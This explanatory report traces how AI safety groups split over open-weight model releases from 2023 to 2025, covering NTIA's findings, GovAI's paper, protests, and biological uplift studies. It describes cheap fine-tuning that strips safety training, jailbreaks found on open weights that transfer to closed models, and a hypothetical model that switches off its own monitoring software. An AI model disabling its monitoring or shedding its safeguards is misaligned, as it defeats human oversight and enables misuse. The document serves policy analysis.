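# How AI safety organizations split over open-weight models, 2023–2025

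## What open weights are and which safety groups are covered

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine how it responds to users, can be downloaded by anyone. Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are all open-weight. Between 2023 and 2025, governments in the United States and Europe had to decide whether to restrict this kind of release, exempt it from rules or encourage it. Organizations that all said they wanted to reduce severe harm from AI gave them opposite advice. Some wanted developers to keep the weights of the most capable models to themselves. Others argued that publishing weights made AI safer, or at least that nobody had shown it made things worse. They disagreed about how much publishing weights mattered and what to compare it with, though few disputed what technically happens when a developer does it.

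### Weights, code and "open source"

A language model is a long calculation. It turns a user's text into numbers, combines them with the model's weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and converts the result into a prediction of the next fragment of text. Engineers choose the structure of the calculation, and training sets the weights. During training, a program runs the model over trillions of text fragments and adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the predictions. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, and anyone who has the file, some code to run it and enough hardware can run the model.

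Developers can give outsiders anything from no access to all of it, and the options run roughly like this:

| Access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted | Use the model through one app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| Programming interface (API) | Send requests from their own software | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| API with fine-tuning | Also train the model further on their own data, on the developer's terms | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
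| Open-weight | Download the weights, run them and change them | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Also study how the developer trained the model | BigScience's BLOOM |
| Fully open | The same, for any purpose | EleutherAI's Pythia |

Everything above "open-weight" in the table counts as closed, because the weights stay with the developer.

Most open-weight models are not open source, though journalists and often the developers themselves call them that. The term comes from software. According to *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025), programmers coined it to keep the practices of the free software movement while shedding its connotations. A programmer can read the Linux kernel's source code, change a line and rebuild the program, but a model's weights are produced by training rather than written by people, and reading them tells a person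 very little. Even the people who trained a model struggle to repeat the training run reliably. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* uses this contrast with Linux to explain why AI needed its own definition.

The Open Source Initiative, which has approved open-source software licences since 1998, published its definition of open-source AI in 2024. Users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. To allow this, the developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers can withhold data they cannot legally share, such as medical records, though critics objected to this exception. When volunteers tested existing models against the definition, Pythia,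 the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo and Google's T5 passed. Llama 2, Mistral's Mixtral, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Grok failed because components were missing, the licence imposed conditions, or both.

The distinction between open-weight and fully open releases matters less for arguments about severe harm than it does to programmers. The weights are enough for someone to run a model, alter it and strip out its refusals. Most of what an open-weight release leaves out is material an auditor would want. The Open Source Initiative complains that without training code and details of the data, outsiders cannot work out where a bias came from. So publishing only the weights probably carries most of the misuse risk of a fully open release, but provides only part of the benefit to outside scrutiny.

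### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on open-weight models, and one of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), wrote the report. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) covers large, broadly trained models that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health, but the three consequences of release that NTIA described apply to models of any size.

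Anyone can modify the model. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new data, can adapt it to a minority language or to legal drafting. It can also stop the model from refusing dangerous requests, and whoever does this can share the altered version. Some changes need no new data, such as quantization, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. All of these changes take far less money and skill than training from scratch, and NTIA expected the difference to keep growing.

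People can also get around the safeguards on closed models, either by "jailbreaking" them with cleverly worded prompts or by using the fine-tuning that some developers sell through an API. But a developer who runs the model can screen the data that customers send and mix safety examples into their fine-tuning. NTIA judged that these defences do not work reliably once people have the weights. Developers can still act before release. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful material from the training data resisted malicious fine-tuning ten times better than defences added afterwards, though the filtering may also remove some of the model's useful abilities.

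The developer also loses the ability to monitor how people use the model and to withdraw it. A company serving a closed model can read requests, suspend an account or replace the model for every user at once. The French company Mistral AI gave up these abilities when it released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central operator who could take the file down.

Finally, users can run the model privately, on their own machines or on rented ones. A hospital or bank may need this to use the model without sending patient or customer records to another company. The same privacy also helps a person planning an attack. People running the largest models have less privacy because they usually use commercial data centres, where a legal demand might reach them.

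No developer can take back a release. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues say is a real obstacle for casual users, but a determined person will find a saved or reposted copy. A flaw discovered later stays in every copy whose owner does not install the fix, and in every product built on those copies. Copies also cross borders, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats managing the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest.

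A restriction does the most good before release because weights cannot be recalled afterward, yet most research on what these models can do uses models that are already out. NTIA warned that evidence strong enough to justify holding a model back might therefore appear only after that model, or one like it, was public. Developers can reduce this problem by releasing a model to progressively larger groups or by giving weights only to vetted researchers, which is known as structured access. A separate question is a release's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond closed models, older open models and web search. In 2024, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

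### Misuse, loss of control and power concentration

Safety groups had several harms in mind, and publishing weights does not affect them all in the same direction.

Misuse risk is the risk that people use a model to cause severe harm, for example by getting help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Loss of control is the risk that an AI system acts against human intentions and nobody can stop it. The US government's definition of a dual-use foundation model already included both risks, covering models that could help non-experts build weapons, automate hacking, or evade human oversight through deception. Power concentration is the risk that a few companies, governments or people gain lasting dominance because they control AI.

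Suppose a company trains a model that can guide an amateur through growing a dangerous virus. The model also sometimes switches off its monitoring software when that software slows it down, and the company's testers have missed this. If the company publishes the weights, an attacker can fine-tune away the refusals on a rented server, and no one will see the conversation that follows. When the monitoring fault is discovered, the company can repair its own copy, but thousands of other copies will still have the fault. If the company keeps the weights private, both problems get smaller. But the same model may be the best tool in the world for designing vaccines, and the company alone would decide who gets to use it, at what price and on what conditions. Nobody outside could build on it or check it properly. If that continued over several generations of models, the company's position could become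 very hard to challenge.

So the first two risks can count against release and the last one for it, but they don't always. Open weights also let academics and non-profits look for dangerous flaws that a developer missed, which might reduce the chance of losing control. Keeping weights private protects people only until someone else publishes an equally capable model, and Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of open ones. Private weights can also be stolen. A stolen model would be about as dangerous as a published one, without any of the precautions a developer might take before publishing, although as of December 2025 no such theft had been publicly confirmed. And a free copy of a very large model does not give much power to people who cannot afford the hardware to run it.

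### The organizations

In this report, a safety group is an organization whose stated purpose includes reducing severe harm from AI. Eight of these groups matter most in the dispute over open-weight models.

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, is a non-profit in Berkeley, California. It set out in 2000 to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, changed its mind within a few years, and now wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved the problem of aligning such systems with human values.
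- The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, does research, trains researchers and argues for safety standards. Its statement on the risk of extinction from AI has more than 700 signatures, among them those of the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.
- The Future of Life Institute has existed since 2014 and works on nuclear war and militarized AI as well as advanced AI in general.
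- The Center for AI Policy lobbied the US Congress for laws against catastrophic AI risks, including a licensing regime, until it ran out of money and closed.
- The Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, is a research institute that advises governments and companies. Many of its alumni have gone on to government, think tanks and the leading AI developers.
- The Future Society, a non-profit in the United States and Europe, works on laws, standards and voluntary rules for AI. Its profile on a recruitment site, Impactpool's *TFS*, dates its focus on advanced systems to 2023.
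- EleutherAI is a non-profit research group that trains language models and publishes them, usually with the data and code. Its researchers have defended this as a help to safety research.
- Anthropic is the company that makes Claude, which it offers through apps and an API while keeping the weights. In 2024 Tech Brew's *A new definition of open source AI could clarify an industry debate* (2024) counted it, with OpenAI, among the companies warning that openness could be dangerous.

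The last two fit the description least well because each has a stake in the outcome of the debate. Anthropic sells access to a closed model, so its warnings about open weights are also warnings about competing products. EleutherAI's way of working depends on being allowed to publish. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but they are a reason to check them against what groups with less at stake were saying.

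A group's stated purpose also doesn't determine its position on open weights. The Future of Life Institute's *Our mission* includes opposition to AI that poses large-scale risks, "including via power concentration". That concern could lead a group to favour releasing weights, or to ask governments to limit dominant AI companies without releasing any. MIRI's position goes further. It holds that nobody should be training these models at all, so even a closed model is a mistake, and publishing its weights makes the mistake permanent.

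Two other organizations with broader aims often took part as allies: the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington group that works on civil rights and liberties online, and Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Both defended open weights and care about AI harms, but severe harm is one concern for them among many. They could still agree on other issues with groups that disagreed with them about weights. For example, in February 2025, when the Trump administration was reportedly about to cut staff at the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that tested advanced models, Fortune (2025) quoted the heads of the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Center for AI Policy objecting to the cuts.

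People in the field would dispute where the boundary of AI safety lies. Researchers commonly distinguish an AI safety community, which has historically worked on technical guarantees and existential risk, from an AI ethics community concerned with fairness, accountability and the immediate effects of algorithms. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes this division and argues for closing it. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the borders as fluid and the names as hotly contested. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) offers a much broader definition, which includes any research project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. It argues that many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, yet talk and act as though much of this work fell outside the field.

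Support for open weights within AI safety looks much stronger if Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology are counted as safety groups. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting that Mozilla organized with Columbia University, treats openness as a safety measure in itself and compares it to security tools that both defenders and attackers have used for decades.

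## 2023: Llama 2 and the first calls to withhold weights

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers, approving their applications one at a time. About a week later someone leaked the files. Guzman (2023), in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate*, reported on 8 March that anyone could download LLaMA, alter it and run it for any purpose. Guzman also cited Vice as saying that no major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public before. Meta said it would continue its open research.

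Meta had tried sharing them only with vetted outsiders, but the weights leaked after about a week. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) attributed the leak to the files' small size. A model's weights usually take up less than 256 gigabytes, so one person can copy them and pass them on without leaving a trace. The researchers expected such leaks to happen often.

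Meta dropped the compromise for its next model, Llama 2, which it released on 18 July 2023. Confino (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*, reported that it was free "for research and commercial use" and contrasted this with OpenAI's retreat from publishing its models. The licence barred commercial use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users and prohibited anyone from using Llama 2's output to train another language model. Robison (2023), in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, read these conditions as a way to shut out competitors. Neither condition addresses misuse. Seger and colleagues pointed out that licence breaches are hard to trace once people have the files, and that someone planning serious harm will not worry about breaking a licence.

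Meta did put work into safety before the release. Its researchers describe the steps in *Llama 2* (2023). They collected hostile prompts along with examples of safe answers and trained the model on them. They built a separate model to score answers for safety and used its scores in further training. They also had the model answer with a hidden instruction to be safe and responsible, then trained it to give the same answers without the instruction. So Llama 2 was a fair test of whether careful safety training means anything once the weights are public. (Meta also published a base version that had none of this training, which rather undercut the effort.)

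### The protest at Meta's office

On 19 September Holly Elmore, who had worked at the think tank Rethink Priorities, published a call to protest outside Meta's San Francisco office. The protest took place on 29 September. Elmore (2023), *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, lists three demands: that Meta stop the irreversible proliferation of model weights, take AI risks seriously, and take responsibility for harms its AIs cause. Only the first named something Meta could start or stop doing the next day. In a statement in insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), Elmore went further and asked for regulation like that for medicines and aircraft, which have to be safe before they go on sale.

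In a later comment on *Tomorrow, the largest AI safety protest ever*, the organizer put the protest's cost at around $2,000, not counting salary, and was happy with the press coverage. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, lists the protest among past ones as "not officially PauseAI". DailyAI reported that one banner read "Don't open source doomsday".

Elmore opened the call by claiming that Meta's frontier models "are fundamentally unsafe". Peter Park, an AI safety researcher at MIT who supported the protest, also pointed to harm already happening, such as non-consensual pornography made with widely released models. DailyAI reported that Elmore also said the policy of releasing weights would become more dangerous as the models became more powerful. Someone who thought Llama 2 was harmless, or even good for the world, could share that concern and not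 want Meta to commit to publishing whatever it built next. Elmore said Meta had made roughly that commitment, and that its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was not worried about bad actors getting hold of even superhuman systems.

IEEE Spectrum's report on the protest, excerpted in beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta's "Irreversible Proliferation" of AI*, also included the opposing view that openness is the only way to ensure trust in AI. Meta kept releasing weights, including those of its Llama 3 and Llama 4 models, over the next two years.

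### GovAI's argument

Seger and some twenty co-authors, several of whom worked at GovAI, made a more cautious case than the protesters did. They argued that models may soon be capable enough to help someone cause extreme harm, that publishing the weights of such a model would probably help attackers more than defenders, and that developers can get much of what openness offers in less dangerous ways. They concluded that developers should keep the weights of some future models private, at least at first. They noted that not every author endorsed every claim.

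"Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" defines a highly capable model as one that performs well across a broad range of mental tasks, often as well as a person or better. It defines extreme harm as serious physical harm or the disruption of functions that a society depends on, and cites earlier work that put the scale at tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The paper avoids the word "frontier" because the frontier moves, and a model that has fallen behind it can be just as dangerous as when it led.

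"Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" recommends that developers assess, before release, how much a model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, attack critical infrastructure or manipulate people very effectively. It sets no benchmark score or amount of computing above which a model is too capable to release. The assessment has to cover what the model could do after an attacker has altered it, so testers need to be able to fine-tune it themselves. OpenAI did a version of this in-house before it released gpt-oss in 2025. If the danger outweighs the benefit, the weights should stay private. This is sensible, but the decision depends almost entirely on the assessment, and two careful people could assess the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

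GovAI's paper hedges on timing, and not entirely consistently. In a footnote, it says that it does not claim existing models are already too risky and makes no prediction about the next generation. Elsewhere, it advises developers to assume that the next generation could be capable of extreme harm. That advice relies on a forecast by Anthropic, which had biosecurity experts test Claude in 2023 and concluded that the help it could give a bad actor was probably small at that point but might become serious within two or three years. The two positions are compatible, since a person can take precautions against something without predicting it. Still, given the footnote, the paper stopped short of the claim that opened Elmore's call.

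Publishing the code of ordinary software usually helps defenders. An attacker could probably have found any bug anyway, the fix is usually quick and complete, and automatic updates deliver it to most users. Seger and colleagues, following earlier work by Shevlane and Dafoe, argue that each of these conditions holds less well for advanced models. Attackers who have the weights can remove safeguards and study the model for weaknesses they would otherwise have struggled to find. Those weaknesses sometimes exist in other models too. Researchers used the weights of Llama 2 and Vicuna, another open model, to develop ways around the models' refusals, and the same methods also worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Claude. Fixes are slow and partial because nobody understands well how the models work inside.

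Users also have less reason to install a model's safety updates than ordinary software patches. A patch normally protects the person who installs it, but a safety update often removes an ability, such as making nude images, so many users will keep the old version.

Cost is not a barrier either. The authors estimated that training the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, while running it on rented hardware cost about $4 an hour. However, they thought adding a dangerous ability would be harder than removing a safeguard, because the attacker needs suitable data and some skill. They called their conclusion about attackers and defenders tentative, since the balance differs from model to model and defences may improve.

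More than a third of the paper covers the benefits of openness, and it concedes many of them.

| What openness offers | What the authors grant | What limits it | Substitutes they propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Many testers find complex failures that a developer misses, and some failures appear only after fine-tuning | Attackers can search for the same failures | Independent auditors, release in stages, rewards for reporting flaws |
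| New applications | Openness helps most here, because businesses can adapt and test a model inside their own products | Little | Plugins that the developer reviews, weights for vetted companies |
| Safety research | Academics often cannot get enough access, and work on a model's internals needs almost full access | Few academics have the computing power to run the largest models | Special APIs for researchers, grants and prizes |
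| Shared control | More people shape how AI develops, and more people profit from it | Few can afford to train a leading model, and the original developer can absorb others' improvements | Citizens' assemblies, democratically chosen oversight boards, regulation |

The alternatives to publishing weights look weakest in the row on shared control. A company can publish weights with a single decision, but a citizens' assembly would have real power over the company's releases only if the company or a government granted that power and kept honoring it when the assembly reached an inconvenient conclusion. The paper is right that a free copy of Llama 2 gives the public no vote on how Meta trains the next model. But a person who has the copy can use it without Meta's permission, and none of the alternatives offers that.

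Research access has a similar problem, which the paper acknowledged. A company that chooses who may study its model, and how, can favour friendly researchers, and even honest researchers can ask only the questions their access allows. The paper suggested that an independent body, perhaps the British government's new Frontier AI Taskforce, should grant access instead. It also proposed letting vetted people download weights privately, roughly as Meta did with LLaMA. To reduce the risk of leaks, it recommended vetting recipients more carefully and giving each copy a hidden fingerprint so that a leak could be traced to its source, which might deter leaks but would not undo them.

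The paper makes recommendations to governments because it doubts that companies would do any of this voluntarily. It lists liability for foreseeable harm, compulsory risk assessments, licensing and fines, but doesn't recommend a particular combination. It warns that companies may use safety as an excuse to hold off competitors, and says that publishing weights remains valuable in most cases. A government official who followed the paper literally in 2023 would have started testing models without banning any.

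### What the evidence showed in 2023 and early 2024

The argument depended on whether safeguards survive the release of a model's weights, and whether a model without them makes a catastrophe more likely. On the first question, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed the safety training from Llama 2's chat models for less than $200 (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, 2023).

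The harder question was whether this mattered, and most of the attention went to biological weapons. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment at MIT. Several of the researchers also belonged to SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, funded the study. They recruited 17 people, from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, and asked them to pose as bioterrorists who were open about their intentions. Participants had one to three hours to find out how to obtain the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. The researchers chose this virus because it would be unlikely to spread widely today, since people have immunity from its modern descendants.

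Every participant used Meta's chat version of the largest Llama 2 model side by side with a variant that no longer refused requests, and could also search the web. Meta's version turned down almost all the openly malicious requests, and the altered version nearly always tried to answer. The researchers then compared the chat logs with a private checklist of what a person would need to know. Nobody had obtained all of it, though one participant came very close. All but one participant found the altered version much more helpful.

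When a participant had missed something, the researchers asked the altered model about it themselves and got the answer each time. But they already knew what to ask and could recognize a wrong reply. The participants couldn't always do that, and lost a lot of time to references the model had invented. The researchers had also trained the altered model on virology papers, which made no appreciable difference. That fits GovAI's view that removing safeguards is easier than adding new abilities.

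The experiment had no control group that used only the web. Everyone had both models and a search engine, so there is no way to tell how much of what they learned they would have found without Llama 2. Perhaps 17 people with Google would also have produced one who came very close. The comparison does show that refusals made a large difference to what Llama 2 would discuss, and that the difference disappears when someone alters the weights. Critics of the safety case emphasized the missing control group in the following months. Gopal and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They argued that a model makes the information quicker to find and easier to understand, and that people are more likely to attempt things that look feasible, but they did not claim that the information was unavailable elsewhere. Their argument seems plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

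Their conclusion about future models was an extrapolation. They took Llama 2's refusals as a stand-in for the near-perfect safeguards of a later model, and assumed that later models would know more and invent less. They conceded that current models had arguably not reached the point where publishing weights does more harm than good, but added flatly, "Future models will."

Their remedy was narrower than GovAI's list. Owners of nuclear power plants are liable for accident damage regardless of fault, and the researchers wanted a similar rule for developers whose weights get out, whether through publication or theft. Developers would be liable for damage above a catastrophic threshold and would have to carry insurance. Insurers would then have a reason to pay for good testing, models with no dangerous biological knowledge would be cheap to insure, and lawmakers would not have to write technical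 standards that soon went out of date. The proposal depends, however, on insurers being able to price an event that has never happened.

### RAND's result

A study with a proper comparison came out a few months later, in January 2024. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a report for the research institute RAND, found no significant difference between the attack plans of teams with and without a language model. The study was a red-team exercise, in which researchers play the attackers. Each of the 12 main teams had three people and worked on one of four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult or a terrorist faction trying to destabilize a region. They had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person to plan a biological attack. In every scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others had the internet plus one of two language models,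 which RAND did not name.

Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND combined the scores for biology and for operations by taking their geometric mean, which punishes a plan that is strong on one and hopeless on the other. The results for the main teams were:

| Access | Average score | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
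| Internet only | 3.52 | | |
| Internet and model A | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and model B | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Both models together | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64 percent of the time (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough for an attacker to use.

It would be a mistake to read this as proof that the models were useless. There were only four teams without a model. On RAND's own figures, the results are compatible with the models having improved plans by most of a point on the 9-point scale, which is about as large as the differences between many of the individual teams. Who was on a team mattered more than what tools it had. RAND ran three extra teams to look at this. Two had little experience of biology or of language models, and although they had a model their plans came last and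 third from last of all 15. The best plan came from a team skilled at getting round safeguards, but the chat logs showed that its members owed their biology mostly to a close reading of published papers. (That team also finished late and missed the full scoring process, which had lowered everyone else's marks by more than half a point on average.)

RAND's results are also hard to apply to open weights because they partly reflect the effect of safeguards, which a person with the weights can remove. The teams complained that model A refused many of their questions, and one said it had gone back to using Google. Gopal and colleagues had tested a model without refusals but had no control group, while RAND had a control group but used models that kept at least some of their refusals. Neither study showed how much a model without safeguards helps beyond what a search engine provides, which is what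 a policymaker would most want to know.

Mouton and colleagues were fairly careful in their report. They wrote that planning a biological attack was beyond what the models of summer 2023 could help with, but that they had not measured how far beyond or studied the laboratory work. They also gave a reason to expect such attacks to be hard for anyone. A database covering 50 years lists 209,706 terrorist attacks. Of these, 36 used a biological weapon, and their median death toll was zero. RAND was less careful in its publicity, where it announced that language models do not increase the risk of an attack. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought this probably overstated the results.

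The null result reached the people who had been worried. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people in AI safety post. The contributor who posted it said it was important to share the finding because they thought they had passed on earlier claims in a monthly newsletter.

### Later tests of newer models

Models improved a great deal after the summer of 2023, and the RAND finding no longer holds for work at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of tasks related to biosecurity. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets with expert scores. The models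 often did better alone than with the novices, which suggests that the novices weren't getting everything they could out of them, and a more practised user might gain more.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public randomized trial of its kind, in which novices carried out laboratory procedures by hand, some with language models and some with only the internet. Few people in either group finished all the tasks, and those with models were not significantly more likely to do so, although they did somewhat better on most individual steps.

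Anthropic's 2023 forecast of two to three years therefore holds up reasonably well for the knowledge a novice can get from a model, but much less well for practical skill. Both studies came out in February 2026, and there are now stronger models than the ones they tested, so the laboratory result in particular may not hold for them.

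## 2023 to early 2024: the safety case for releasing weights

GovAI wanted developers to keep the weights of some future models private for safety. By then EleutherAI had spent two years arguing that safety was a reason to publish weights. By its own account, EleutherAI was started in July 2020 by Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao as a chat server for people who wanted to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 in the open. People worried about AI risk objected, and the group responded in 2021 with *Why release a large language model*, which calls AI safety one of the most important problems anyone could work on, perhaps the most important, but still defends the release.

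EleutherAI thought there was hardly any secret left to protect. It believed OpenAI had done more than 99 percent of the damage by publishing its GPT-3 paper, which showed that a simple method worked given enough money. Well-funded organizations in several countries were already using that method. EleutherAI also expected the most dangerous 1 percent of bad actors to do nearly all the harm, and thought nobody could keep the technology from them. This is reasonable for governments and large companies, but less so for the attacker Gopal and colleagues later had in mind, who has no training and little money and might benefit greatly from a free download.

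EleutherAI also wanted researchers with small budgets to study large models before such models became dangerous. It was confident that a copy of GPT-3 would not end the world, because GPT-3 already existed and nothing terrible had happened. But it would not publish a model with a quadrillion parameters (weights), more than 5,000 times as many as GPT-3, because nobody could know what the model might do. So EleutherAI, like GovAI, thought that some future models should stay private. GovAI described the tests a developer should run, but neither group named the level of ability at which publishing should stop.

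### Research that needs the weights

An outsider can learn a lot about a closed model by prompting it and recording its answers, but usually needs more than that to find out why it gave an answer. As a model processes a sentence, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in the activations that match a concept or a step in the calculation, then alter a pattern to see whether the answer changes. They need the weights to do this, and usually also to test new ways of training a model to behave well.

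Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in *Open source AI has been vital for alignment* (2023) that almost every open release so far had been good for humanity. He expected alignment to come more from practical tinkering than from a theoretical breakthrough, so the number of people tinkering mattered. He thought the largest companies probably had no more than 50 people each on alignment and interpretability, a few hundred in all, and that far more people worked on these problems in universities or as hobbyists. He also argued that company teams follow each other's work closely and tend to try the same things, while thousands of PhD students and amateurs try different ones.

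Millidge asked what would have happened if a 2019 decree had ended the release of large models, leaving Google's BERT as the last big open language model. Researchers could still have studied BERT and some older image-recognition networks, but they would have lost nearly all the interpretability work on modern language models. They would also have lost the eight months of outside experiments with training on human feedback that followed LLaMA. Few people outside the big companies had been able to run such experiments before.

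Millidge then argued that withholding weights to give safety research more time would slow that research more than it slowed AI progress in general. Companies can build most AI products on someone else's API, and can copy ideas from papers or hire people who know them, but alignment researchers mostly cannot work that way.

The evidence for this is real but narrower than the conclusion. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists 11 examples of research that used open models, drawn from a longer collection by Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director. In one, researchers explained a behaviour of the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, in terms of its internal parts. Nobody in GovAI's camp was asking developers to withhold models like GPT-2. Millidge doubted that models of that size were enough to solve alignment, but also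 thought that in a world without coordination problems the best plan would be to pause around the level of GPT-3 and study the models that existed. That suggests there was still plenty to learn from models well behind the frontier.

The same list includes research on bypassing refusals, which began with open models and then succeeded against closed ones. GovAI's paper had cited that research as a danger of publishing weights, while Kapoor and colleagues count it as a benefit. Both readings are fair. The attack worked on GPT-4 because closed models had a weakness their developers had not fixed, and open weights let outsiders find it, whatever their intentions.

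Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire*, written in September 2023 for an online debate about pausing AI development, is often read alongside these arguments. Belrose wrote that researchers make AI safer by watching it fail, correcting it and watching again, and that a pause would leave them unable to test their ideas on anything stronger than GPT-4. As evidence, Belrose pointed to the years before GPT-3, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to study and, in Belrose's view, developed theories that mostly came to nothing.

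Belrose also called AI systems white boxes, because a developer can read every number in a model and change it throughout training, which nobody can do with the connections in a child's brain. Belrose concluded that training would almost surely weaken any secret plan to kill people, since such a plan does nothing to improve the model's scores. Some commenters disagreed, pointing out that training rewards planning, which might lead a capable system to seek power. They added that interpretability tools could not yet distinguish a model that behaves well everywhere from one that behaves well only in situations like its training. They seem right that reading every number is far from understanding what the numbers do.

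Belrose's essay does not discuss publishing weights. A company has full white-box access to its model even if it keeps the weights private, so someone could accept everything Belrose wrote and still want only the company's own staff to do the safety work. Arguing from the essay to public release also requires Millidge's claim that the companies have too few people.

### Scrutiny from outside

Outsiders might also find faults that a developer has missed or would prefer not to discuss. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to Senator Chuck Schumer's AI Insight Forum roundtables, Biderman wrote of closed models that "their dangers are just hidden". Biderman argued that safety filters on commercial models were easy to get round and were better at making models look safe than at making them safe. Companies regularly suspended the accounts of researchers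 who tested their models' limits, and Biderman did not think audits by company-approved firms were a good enough substitute.

Much of this supports releasing more than weights. EleutherAI publishes its training data, so anyone can check whether a model has memorized a passage or where it might have picked up a prejudice. Biderman complained that even companies that released their models were disclosing less and less about how they had trained them. The senators were asked for public funding for computing and, above all, for clarity about copyright, because legal uncertainty was discouraging developers from sharing data.

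Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* brought the argument about scrutiny to a much wider public in October 2023. It concedes that people can abuse open models, but says the same is true of proprietary technology and that public access makes technology safer. It rejects as naive the idea that only tight proprietary control can prevent society-wide harm, warns that hasty regulation could concentrate power, and calls openness "an antidote, not a poison". Its 1,821 signatories include Biderman and Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI, the computer scientist Deborah Raji, Center for Democracy and Technology head Alexandra Reeve Givens, and ministers from France and Taiwan. Meta's Yann LeCun and three people from Mistral AI, whose employers had a commercial interest in the subject, also signed.

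Most of what the statement asks for is compatible with the GovAI paper, which did not claim that proprietary control was the only path and said that publishing weights was still valuable in most cases. The signatories acknowledged that they had different views on how developers should manage and release open models. The statement does not mention any model that should stay private or explain how to recognize one.

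At least two people signed both Mozilla's statement and the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning about extinction published five months earlier. One was Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister. The other, the security expert Bruce Schneier, is a poor example of someone torn between the two positions. Within days of signing the extinction warning, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI could cause human extinction, that he had read the sentence as putting AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war, and that he should "learn not to sign on to group statements".

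Other signatories of the Center for AI Safety's extinction warning were on opposite sides of the research. The biologist Kevin Esvelt co-wrote the MIT influenza study with Gopal. The computer scientist Dawn Song co-wrote the paper by Kapoor and colleagues, which criticized that study. At least nine of her 24 co-authors had signed Mozilla's statement.

In a post on open models, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledged that public scrutiny has worked well for software. Like researchers at GovAI, it warned that flaws in AI can be harder to patch and that fixes may never reach altered copies.

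### Access without publication

GovAI's answer to the research argument was to give researchers access and withhold the weights from everyone else. A reader of Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, similarly asked why not give reputable universities managed access without also giving the model to terrorists and hostile states.

Kapoor and colleagues replied that companies regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat experiments that used them. They added that built-in safeguards obstruct some legitimate studies, citing researchers who needed an unfiltered model to simulate an online community, including its rude and toxic posts. Biderman's suspended accounts show that a company controlling access to its models can cut off the people studying them. Millidge thought that prompting a model through an API was nearly useless for alignment.

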